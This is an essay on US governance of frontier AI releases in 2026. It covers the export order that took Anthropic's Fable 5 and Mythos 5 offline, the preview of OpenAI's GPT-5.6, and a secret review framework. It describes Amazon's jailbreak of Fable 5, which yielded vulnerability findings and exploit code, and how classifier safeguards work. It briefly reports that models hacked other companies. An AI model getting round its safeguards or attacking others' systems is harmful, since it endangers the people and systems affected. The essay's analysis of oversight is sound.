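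Thirteen days gave defenders little time to repair software. Google probably benefited more, because it could use the time to finish its safeguards. If so, the refusal worked mainly as a condition on the release.

### Marketing and computing power

Sceptics suspect other motives. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is, and a limited release needs fewer chips than a general one. Some of the evidence fits. Google published Argon's results on 18 benchmarks while few outsiders could try the model, and Argon led outright on 12 by one count that Riley cites. Google also planned to begin the wider release with paying customers. Anthropic's leaked warning came from a draft announcement, so it doesn't show what managers were telling each other in private.

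Anthropic says it held Mythos back because such abilities will soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and defenders need a head start. Google says that releasing a model this capable safely "requires a phased approach". The British assessment supports Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do, though a company can still profit from announcing a real danger.

A shortage of computing power seems a weaker explanation. Anthropic offered a large amount of free use, and Google launched Argon at half its eventual price, which would be odd if either were very short of chips. Still, a few hundred organisations may need far less computing power than the general public, and outsiders cannot rule out a shortage without knowing how much spare capacity each company had.

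Anthropic's motive for holding Mythos back affects how far anyone can rely on it to refuse again. If the April 2026 decision was also good for business, it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when a refusal would clearly cost it money.

### Use inside the companies

Neither decision stopped the developer from using its own model. When Google announced the hold, thousands of its employees were already using Argon, and its internal teams had the version without cyber safeguards. Google used Argon agents to rewrite software and free more than 300 tebibytes of memory across its data centres. Maintaining core infrastructure is one of the "privileged tasks" that Charnock and colleagues warn about. Anthropic was also using Mythos, as one of its own launch partners.

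Under Google's framework, a model that could help hackers needs extra safeguards only for external deployment. Google considers existing controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, enough for its own staff. If a model might evade oversight or greatly accelerate AI research, "high-risk" internal deployments also need the governance function's approval. But Google itself judges whether a model is that capable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research.

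Anthropic must publish risk analyses, but it can do so after internal use has begun. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It also publishes full risk reports every three to six months, which cover internal deployments since the previous report. So even when the trustees must approve a report, staff may already have been using the model for months.

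The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for a review. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval, and asks them to comment within 30 days. A reviewer who thought Anthropic should stop using a model internally could say so publicly, but the company's staff could keep using it.

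## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's managers decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. On 12 June the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two newer models that they had decided to release, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic needed a government licence before letting foreigners use them. The company switched both off for everyone that night. According to Fortune (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

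### The dispute over Project Glasswing

The government had been limiting access to Anthropic's models since the spring without a formal order. In late April, Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 companies to Project Glasswing, which then had about 50 members, but the White House told it not to, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. One reason was security. Another was that the AI adviser David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. A spokesperson answered in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint".

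In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the White House had any legal say in the matter, but noted that Anthropic honoured the refusal anyway. The refusal therefore worked as a veto, even though the White House had no clear formal power to impose one.

The order held for only a few weeks. Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to Herald Business, the combined total is close to the number of new members Anthropic announced on 2 June, which was about 150 in 15 countries.

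Officials suspected that one of the late additions to the list, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China, according to a Washington Post report cited in Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Other press accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any basis for linking it with China. According to the Post's account, as summarised in Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, Anthropic took several days to release the new names, and the administration began considering export controls during the delay. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it threatened Anthropic with such controls after learning of the South Korean company's access, but a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut the company off without any such threat.

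The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, part of the government already wanted the order when Amazon gave it a reason to issue one. Gizmodo advises some caution because the Post's sources were anonymous and its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman. An account that starts with Anthropic's customer list makes Amazon look less responsible for what followed.

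### From the launch to the shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing members. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

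Officials could have objected before the launch, when no one yet depended on the model. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic says the company gave notice of the launch several times and the government did not object. Anthropic itself says it had explicit approval. An administration official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said publicly at the launch that no model could be made completely resistant to jailbreaks, so both accounts may be accurate.

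Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Accounts differ on how the news reached the White House. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Andy Jassy, its chief executive, brought it up on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else, and that White House officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Bessent was leading the response to Mythos because AI-driven hacking threatened banks. Jassy spoke to him the same day and said he was also worried about other laboratories' frontier models.

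Axios's sources describe a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave a third account to a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call", he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks and would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

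On Friday 12 June, by one official's account, the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. That deadline would have been 2.30 p.m. The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5.21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Gizmodo treats the 90 minutes as the time allowed for complying with the letter, which would put the deadline in the evening.

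On President Trump's instructions, Lutnick also phoned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to warn him that the letter was coming. Amodei called back after reading it and realising that it would mean taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to repair the flaw or pull the model and Anthropic would do neither, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company first said the issue was not real and it would do nothing. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

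Both sides agree that Anthropic argued the bypass was trivial and that the models were still running when the letter came, so they disagree mainly about whether arguing amounted to refusing. The option of a repair was probably of little use that afternoon, since the repair that officials finally accepted took more than two weeks. An official also said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, a condition Anthropic could not have met by changing Fable.

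### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The letter imposed a licence requirement but did not formally order a shutdown. The requirement was based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and BIS's regulations under it, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS's public list of controlled items had no category for AI model parameters because the Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created one.

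BIS can act without the list by sending an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Kessler told the House committee that a letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that this one had received no interagency review.

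Lutnick cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One section of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power over emerging technologies before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

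The regulations also contain the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt.

On the government's reading, Anthropic needed a licence for Fable 5 to answer a customer in Toronto that Friday evening, because that was an export. It also needed one for the model to answer a Canadian in Chicago on a work visa, because that was a deemed export, but not to answer an American at the next desk. Anthropic might have blocked the Toronto customer by location, but it had no reliable way to tell the two people in Chicago apart. Because Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the safe course was to block all users.

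Export law gave Commerce no power to cut off Americans, but they lost access anyway because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If the account of Lutnick's second conversation with Amodei is right, Lutnick intended this. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have included some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments with serial numbers. This is a good objection for open-weight models, but Fable 5 ran on servers under contract to one American company, which could turn it off in an evening.

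### The legal objections

The lawyers mainly doubted whether Anthropic had exported anything. A customer of Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's parameters stay on the server. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown points out that these opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

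One possible reply from Commerce is that access might in time give the technology away, because a foreign laboratory could send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak, because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

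Rozenshtein considered a different theory, in which an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool would itself be controlled "technology". He called the government's authority plausible partly for this reason. But the theory covers only dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick's letter named the models, so the ban also applied to a foreigner's harmless requests, such as asking for a recipe. Rozenshtein thought Commerce could defend such a broad ban only by showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which the two sides disputed.

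The order also reached far beyond the countries covered by the military intelligence rule. Mayer Brown accepted that what the models could reportedly do gave a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but knew of no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act sets out for emerging technologies, and whether other models had the same capability.

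Free speech was another possible ground for challenging the order. Courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, and the export regulations exempt widely disseminated software. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". If Anthropic's users never receive its software, there has been no export, but it is also harder to claim the exemption by saying that the company has published the software. A lawyer could still argue the two points as alternatives.

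No court ruled on these questions while the order was in force. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so an injunction would have had little effect. The government obtained the shutdown, and later the concessions, without having to defend its reading of the law before a judge.

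Days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found "unacceptable risks", provided there were protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated in its 12 June statement that officials should have this power, under a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Lutnick's letter met few of those conditions. It was private and gave no specifics about the danger, and Anthropic said the government had supplied only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

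A sceptic might reply that a regulated company can support regulation in general while objecting to each order it receives. Congress had not created such a process by June 2026, so Anthropic had not had to show whether it would accept an unwelcome decision from one.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could produce the exploit demonstration. Chinese intelligence services could therefore have done everything in Amazon's report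 without Fable 5.

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June supporting Anthropic's position.

Officials thought the bypass was much more serious. Sacks said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. This partly answers Anthropic's comparison, because although weaker models could repeat what Amazon had got out of Fable 5, an attacker using the same method on a stronger model might have got more.

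Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique fell within the safety margin of Fable 5's safeguards. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, monitor each conversation and block requests that look harmful. Anthropic creates the margin by setting them to block many requests that are probably harmless as well, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets a user into the margin, where the answers are still unlikely to do harm. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June.

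On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about what Amazon found. It named the models it had tested, and outside experts agreed with it, though Moussouris saw the report because Anthropic chose to show it to her. A US official said the government ran its own tests, but the results are not public. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that someone could have pushed the same technique further, because showing that other models can do the same tasks does not rule it out.

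Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases, tells the user, and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of this increase, so it is hard to judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. The 99 per cent figure also measures performance against only one known technique, so it gives little evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

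According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". An unnamed US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected the company's first set of changes as inadequate. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong overall and still wanted this gap closed. But if the government's own testers thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, their assessment gives little support to the decision to take a public model offline.

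Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the method. Going by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on what it adds to existing tools. If the scale had existed in June, officials would presumably have given the technique a higher score, but they would have had to explain why.

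### Why only Anthropic?

The administration's public explanation was that only Mythos-class models were powerful enough to threaten national security. This could explain why officials did not act against GPT-5.5, but not why they let Fable 5 launch on Tuesday and wanted it offline by Friday.

Suspicion about China may have mattered as much. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the controls were partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This is consistent with the reason Lutnick gave in his letter and with the earlier dispute over the Korean company. The suspected access is a weaker reason for shutting off Fable 5, a version with restricted hacking abilities.

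Others suspected retaliation. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export controls. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated.

Officials also gave reporters another explanation, which was Anthropic's attitude. One source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix or pause the model. Another suggested that, since perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible, Anthropic might only need to change its manner so that everyone felt "safe, secure and happy". If attitude was decisive, the company's tone on one Friday mattered more than the tests its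 model had passed. Amazon's report explains the timing better than any of these explanations, and the lost trust over Glasswing probably explains why officials had so little patience when the report arrived.

### The talks and the return of the models

Talks began the next day. On Saturday 13 June Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, spoke with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its head of policy, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. By Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse.

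Brown became the main negotiator. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Amodei had taken a hands-off role and that this reduced friction. One of Axios's sources denied that Amodei had ever stepped aside for someone else, and said Brown was there because he could go through the technical details line by line with government specialists.

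Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it was the more dangerous model and had fewer safeguards. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it without a licence to a list of organisations the government had chosen, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). About 200 firms had had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month, and Anthropic described the approved group as small. Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone.

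On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. The public had been able to use it for four days before losing access for nearly three weeks.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal.

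Anthropic said it would give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also said it would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. These commitments do not give the government a formal veto over the next model. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary process set out in a presidential order of 2 June.

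Commerce had therefore imposed a delay and secured a condition. It also kept some control over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad, much as it had in the spring, before the order.

### Amazon's part

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its cloud business supplied Anthropic with computing power and sold access to Fable 5. Amazon could have stopped selling that access, but this would have achieved little because customers could have bought it from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic.

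Amazon passed information to the government but blocked nothing itself. Because the government could bind Anthropic and every cloud company at once, this had more effect than Amazon could have had as a host. Amazon was well placed to do this because its researchers were testing the model and its chief executive could reach the Treasury secretary within a day. The government's own testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch but had apparently not raised this problem.

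Amazon had no say in how officials used the information it passed on. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls, though he would almost certainly have known that relations between Anthropic and the administration were strained. Amazon seems unlikely to have planned to get Fable 5 taken off the market, since it had invested in Anthropic and the model was Anthropic's best product. One engineer said some Amazon employees joked that the company had "snitched". Amazon stepped back from the negotiations over restoring access, but it helped Anthropic and the government review the report.

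## GPT-5.6 and the White House review of new models

In late June 2026, officials kept OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from the general public just by asking the company to hold it back. The government was then setting up a review of new models that was supposed to be voluntary. But a request can work as a veto if the company expects worse treatment for refusing, and OpenAI had a recent example of what that could look like. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used a formal order to take Fable 5 offline, and the model was still unavailable.

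### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals mainly with hacking. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop secret tests of what AI models can do in a cyberattack. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if it scores above a threshold, which the director of the NSA sets after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

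The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model in development met the definition. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to select those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials argued for weeks over how strict and how compulsory the testing should be, which delayed the order.

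In the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press accounts usually describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have exclusive access, so a developer could complete the 30 days and start a limited release without having a date for a general one.

These provisions are in section 3, which ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection, because officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws, as section 5 confirms. Commerce's export powers come from an act of Congress, so the letter that shut down Fable 5 ten days later did not breach the order. Section 5 also states that the order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer who thought a request had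 become a licensing requirement would have to sue under another law.

### Thirteen days in preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch. It began cooperating before Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, according to Axios, so fear of the same treatment cannot have been its original reason. But there was already some pressure in May, when people at leading AI companies said they were working with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

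The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, discussed the model with Sam Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told his staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

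The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Altman wrote on social media that the preview replaced "the open access launch we were planning on" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). His post is unusually good evidence of a veto, because outsiders rarely know what a developer would have done without the objection. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch but had not expected the government to approve each customer (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026).

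OpenAI was more guarded in its own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, but did not say that officials had approved the partners. It gave the model's new abilities as one reason for a phased release. It also objected to the arrangement, saying it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It said it had agreed because this was the strongest path to wider availability within weeks.

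A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support this. Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework.

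The reason applies less well to the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, which OpenAI also held back. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, an earlier model, at half the price. But OpenAI reported strong improvements in hacking ability across all three versions, so officials may have had some grounds for including Terra and Luna.

CAISI did more testing during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released all three versions the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

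Altman said the company had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Nobody outside the talks can therefore tell whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer. The changes may have improved safeguards against hacking or mainly reassured officials.

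OpenAI said it had received the go-ahead from government leadership. A White House official denied this to Axios: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official was legally correct, since no law required OpenAI to wait. But the request changed the launch date and the list of customers, so officials had an effective veto for 13 days.

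### Who picks the first customers

On 17 July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration would also decide which organisations got early access to new frontier models. Until then developers had mostly chosen these organisations themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. The government would choose them through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that it had launched that week. One source said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future rollouts. The White House again replied that it did not approve releases.

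The June order provides for a clearinghouse only to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. A separate provision describes developers and officials choosing trusted partners together. If CNBC's sources are right, officials had taken over that choice. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* called the result "de facto distribution authority", acquired without legislation or a regulatory agency. The GPT-5.6 preview and the earlier dispute over Glasswing's membership are firmer evidence that officials were vetting customers, because the CNBC report relies on anonymous sources.

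Two weeks of early access to a model with strong hacking skills lets a bank find and repair its own flaws before its competitors can fix theirs, and lets a software company start building products on the model sooner. Approving 20 companies therefore inevitably favors some companies over others, at least for a few weeks, although the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to the White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complained that appointees were deciding access company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight" (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

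### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed that the framework called for by the June order was ready by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House showed it to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Fortune (2026) reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. The administration decided not to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by then a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for publication, and most open-source developers had not seen the text.

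Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the August meetings. They told Axios, for another *Scoop* (2026), that a covered model is one with closed parameters, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release. Testing a near-final version is more informative, but it leaves the developer little time to fix a serious flaw before launch.

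During the 30-day review, a model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Axios does not specify whose employees. If the limits cover the developer's own staff, the framework would restrict internal deployment, which American law otherwise mostly leaves to companies. But the limits seem more likely to cover government staff, because the June order requires safeguards against insiders misusing models that developers share.

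Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, leads the review jointly with Bessent and Lutnick, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If each of them expects to be satisfied, as Lutnick did over GPT-5.6, a model is more likely to meet an objection. For example, if four offices each had an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. The developer also may not know whose objection it has to answer.

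Open-weight models are exempt from the review, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). But officials told companies that they were considering extending the review to these models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

The exemption is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a review before release. OpenAI can withdraw GPT-5.6 if someone finds a dangerous flaw, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a veto could work only before release. One defence of the exemption is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, but the gap was closing. In July the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which CNBC reported had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

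Another defence is that Washington cannot make Moonshot submit its models, so vetting only American open models might send users to Chinese ones. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made a broader version of this argument when Kimi K3 came out, warning that other countries would not follow American rules and that the US could lose the AI race by slowing itself down. The same reasoning counts against long reviews of closed models, because keeping a new American model from an attacker for a month achieves less if a foreign model of similar ability is already available.

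### The releases that followed

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, starting with selected customers (Geo News, *OpenAI begins rollout of powerful new AI model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The company said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). The staged launch fits the framework, but it is not evidence that officials asked for it, because OpenAI had already slowed work on Astra in August under its own safety rules.

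The evidence on other autumn releases is also mixed. Google gave officials early access to Gemini 4 Argon and kept the model from the public for 13 days, but it cited its own concerns about hackers. OpenAI attributed the September delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to safety concerns among its researchers. Officials reportedly approved customers one by one for GPT-5.6, but there is no public evidence that they did so for either of these models.

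Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is following it or its own policy. The difference may also be fading. If developers now plan limited releases because they expect officials to want them, the government gets the delay without asking for it.

### Is this licensing in all but name?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though he concedes that no single step does. In his view, the administration now determines the standards that frontier models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. He also sees the export order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to any company that declines to take part in the review.

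Conner's main concern is who controls the process. He gives two hypothetical examples of what secret rules could allow. Before an election, officials could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and exclude the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a rival in which his family had invested. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills on frontier models.

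Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly told Gao that the White House was running a system of "soft compliance". She said that once the White House decides a model threatens national security, the company cannot realistically refuse.

There is also a good case for vetting models before release. Delaying a release does much less damage than a shutdown, because no customers depend on the model yet. Government testers may know of threats through classified intelligence that the developer has never seen, and early access gives defenders time to repair their systems. Developers can also miss dangers in their own models. In July OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed that their models had hacked other companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Altman, who had reason to resent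 the process, said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

These arguments support testing, but they do little to justify keeping the rest of the process secret. Officials have a reason to hide the hacking tests, since developers could train their models to pass them and attackers might learn from them. Officials could still publish how they define a covered model, how they choose partners and how to contest a decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, said the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

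"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had none of the protections that a licensing law normally provides: published criteria, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and some way to appeal. Unlike a company operating without a required licence, OpenAI could lawfully have launched on 26 June, and officials would then have had to find a legal power to stop it. The description is harder to support for the autumn releases, because the public evidence does not show that officials decided when or to whom the companies released their models.

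### What a refusal would have cost

The closest thing to a refusal was Anthropic's response to officials on 12 June. Anthropic denies that it refused, and the response concerned a model already on the market. The Center for American Progress relies heavily on this case and does not name any developer that turned down a review of an unreleased model. The threat behind the requests is therefore credible, but the only example of officials carrying it out is disputed.

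OpenAI might have agreed anyway to avoid a longer delay. For a rough calculation, suppose agreeing meant waiting 14 days, since Altman told his staff he hoped for a wide release a "couple of weeks" after the preview. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. If refusing risked an order of that length, and every lost day did equal harm, agreeing would have been the better choice only if the chance of an order exceeded 14/19, or about 74 per cent.

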